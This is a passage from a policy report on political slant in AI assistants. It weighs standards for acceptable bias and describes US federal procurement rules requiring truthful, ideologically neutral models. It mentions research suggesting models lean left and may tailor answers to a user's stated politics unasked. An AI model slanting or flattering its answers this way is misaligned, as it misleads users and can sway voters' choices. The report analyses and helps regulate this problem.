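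The developer has to decide how much slant to tolerate before anyone knows the margin. Suppose the state's margin without the slant is equally likely to fall anywhere from 500,000 votes for one candidate to 500,000 for the other. A slant that shifts the margin by 10,000 votes then has a 1% chance of reversing the result. If twice as many voters used the assistant, the shift would be 20,000 votes and the chance 2%. The slant either reverses the state's result or doesn't, but its expected effect is roughly proportional to the number of users, as in the formula H = N × p × s.

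Severity is harder to fit into the formula. The winner governs everyone in the country, including people who have never used the assistant, and nearly half of voters would welcome the reversal. Adding up gains and losses therefore doesn't explain why a reversal would be wrong. A better objection is that voters are supposed to choose the government, and an error in one company's product would have chosen it instead. That objection becomes stronger as more voters use the same assistant, because a slant in a product with few users could rarely decide the result.

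### Competing standards for an acceptable slant

Anthropic's paired prompts suit a standard that requires equal treatment in each answer. A developer can apply this standard before release, without predicting how many people will use the assistant or how they will vote. The standard also doesn't penalise an accurate answer for helping a candidate. But it applies to each interaction separately, so a lean too small to fail would pass whether the assistant had a thousand users or 75 million. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy if the test requires equally strong cases for two positions when the evidence supports only one.

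A cap on total influence would account for the number of users directly. If an assistant could move no more than 15,000 votes, one with 7.5 million voters among its users could shift their support by 0.2 points, while one with 75 million could shift it by only 0.02. The tolerated shift would be inversely proportional to the number of users, as under the bank rule that limits expected losses. But nobody could enforce such a cap by experiment, because detecting a 0.02-point shift would require about 98 million people in each of two groups, and the whole electorate is only 150 million. A cap would also count votes that changed because of accurate information, such as a true report that a candidate had taken bribes. To exclude those votes, an official would have to decide which information may influence voters.

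OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) puts more weight on user choice. The company wants ChatGPT to be objective by default and lets users adjust its tone and give it standing instructions. A user who asks for a socialist's view of a budget has little reason to object to a socialist slant in the answer. But user choice doesn't correct a slanted default for people who never change it, and they may not know about the slant. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest a further difficulty, since a model may adapt to a user's politics when she mentions them without asking for a matching answer.

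Variety among assistants could limit their total effect on votes even if each had a slant. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes two possible futures, one in which models compete to offer different, informed political views and one in which billionaires control what people read. If 60% of the 75 million users had an assistant that leaned left by 0.2 points and 40% had one that leaned right by as much, the net effect would be 30,000 votes, compared with 150,000 if all the assistants leaned the same way.

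So far the variety seems limited, since Americans saw nearly all of the 24 models as leaning towards the Democrats. The most likely exception is xAI's Grok, but *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* cites some evaluations that place it with the left-leaning majority and another that found it the only right-leaning model among eight. Variety could also lead people to choose assistants that agree with them, which would reduce the net shift in votes but might deepen the division between parties.

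### Neutrality rules for federal purchases

The US government has chosen a neutrality standard for the models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains to federal agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies.

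His memo of 11 December 2025 sets out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because the rule for developers refers to intention, it is unclear whether a slight lean that a model picked up by accident from its training data would violate the second principle.

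New contracts must include terms on both principles. Vendors must supply documents such as a model card and give users a way to report violations. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Agencies may also ask for bias test results, including results from paired political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) described the new requirements in a letter that May. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

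The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since loosened its standard. The agency's June 2026 draft would have required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and banned contractors from introducing partisan bias through training data, system prompts or other means, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final clause, issued on 28 September, calls only for reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. It has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October, and formal rulemaking with public comment will follow, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

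FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says the changes suggest how unworkable the earlier requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike.

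The Defense Department kept both original principles in its guidance, which Harper (2026) reported on 23 October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may violate the principles, and officials may adapt the model contract language to the complexity and risk of each purchase (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly, which could deter smaller contractors.

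A process that starts with a notice about a suspect output works better for obvious failures than for mild tendencies, because no single answer reveals a mild tendency. Vought's memo lets agencies ask for bias tests that could reveal such tendencies, but it doesn't set a passing score.

Neither the memo nor the GSA clause, as reported, lowers the permitted slant as the number of users rises. The closest provision is a footnote in the memo that lets agencies ask for more documentation when a model will serve the public. Much like the EU's duties on electoral risk, this increases scrutiny without lowering the tolerance. The purchasing rules apply only to what the government buys, so they don't directly govern the assistant a voter uses at home before an election.
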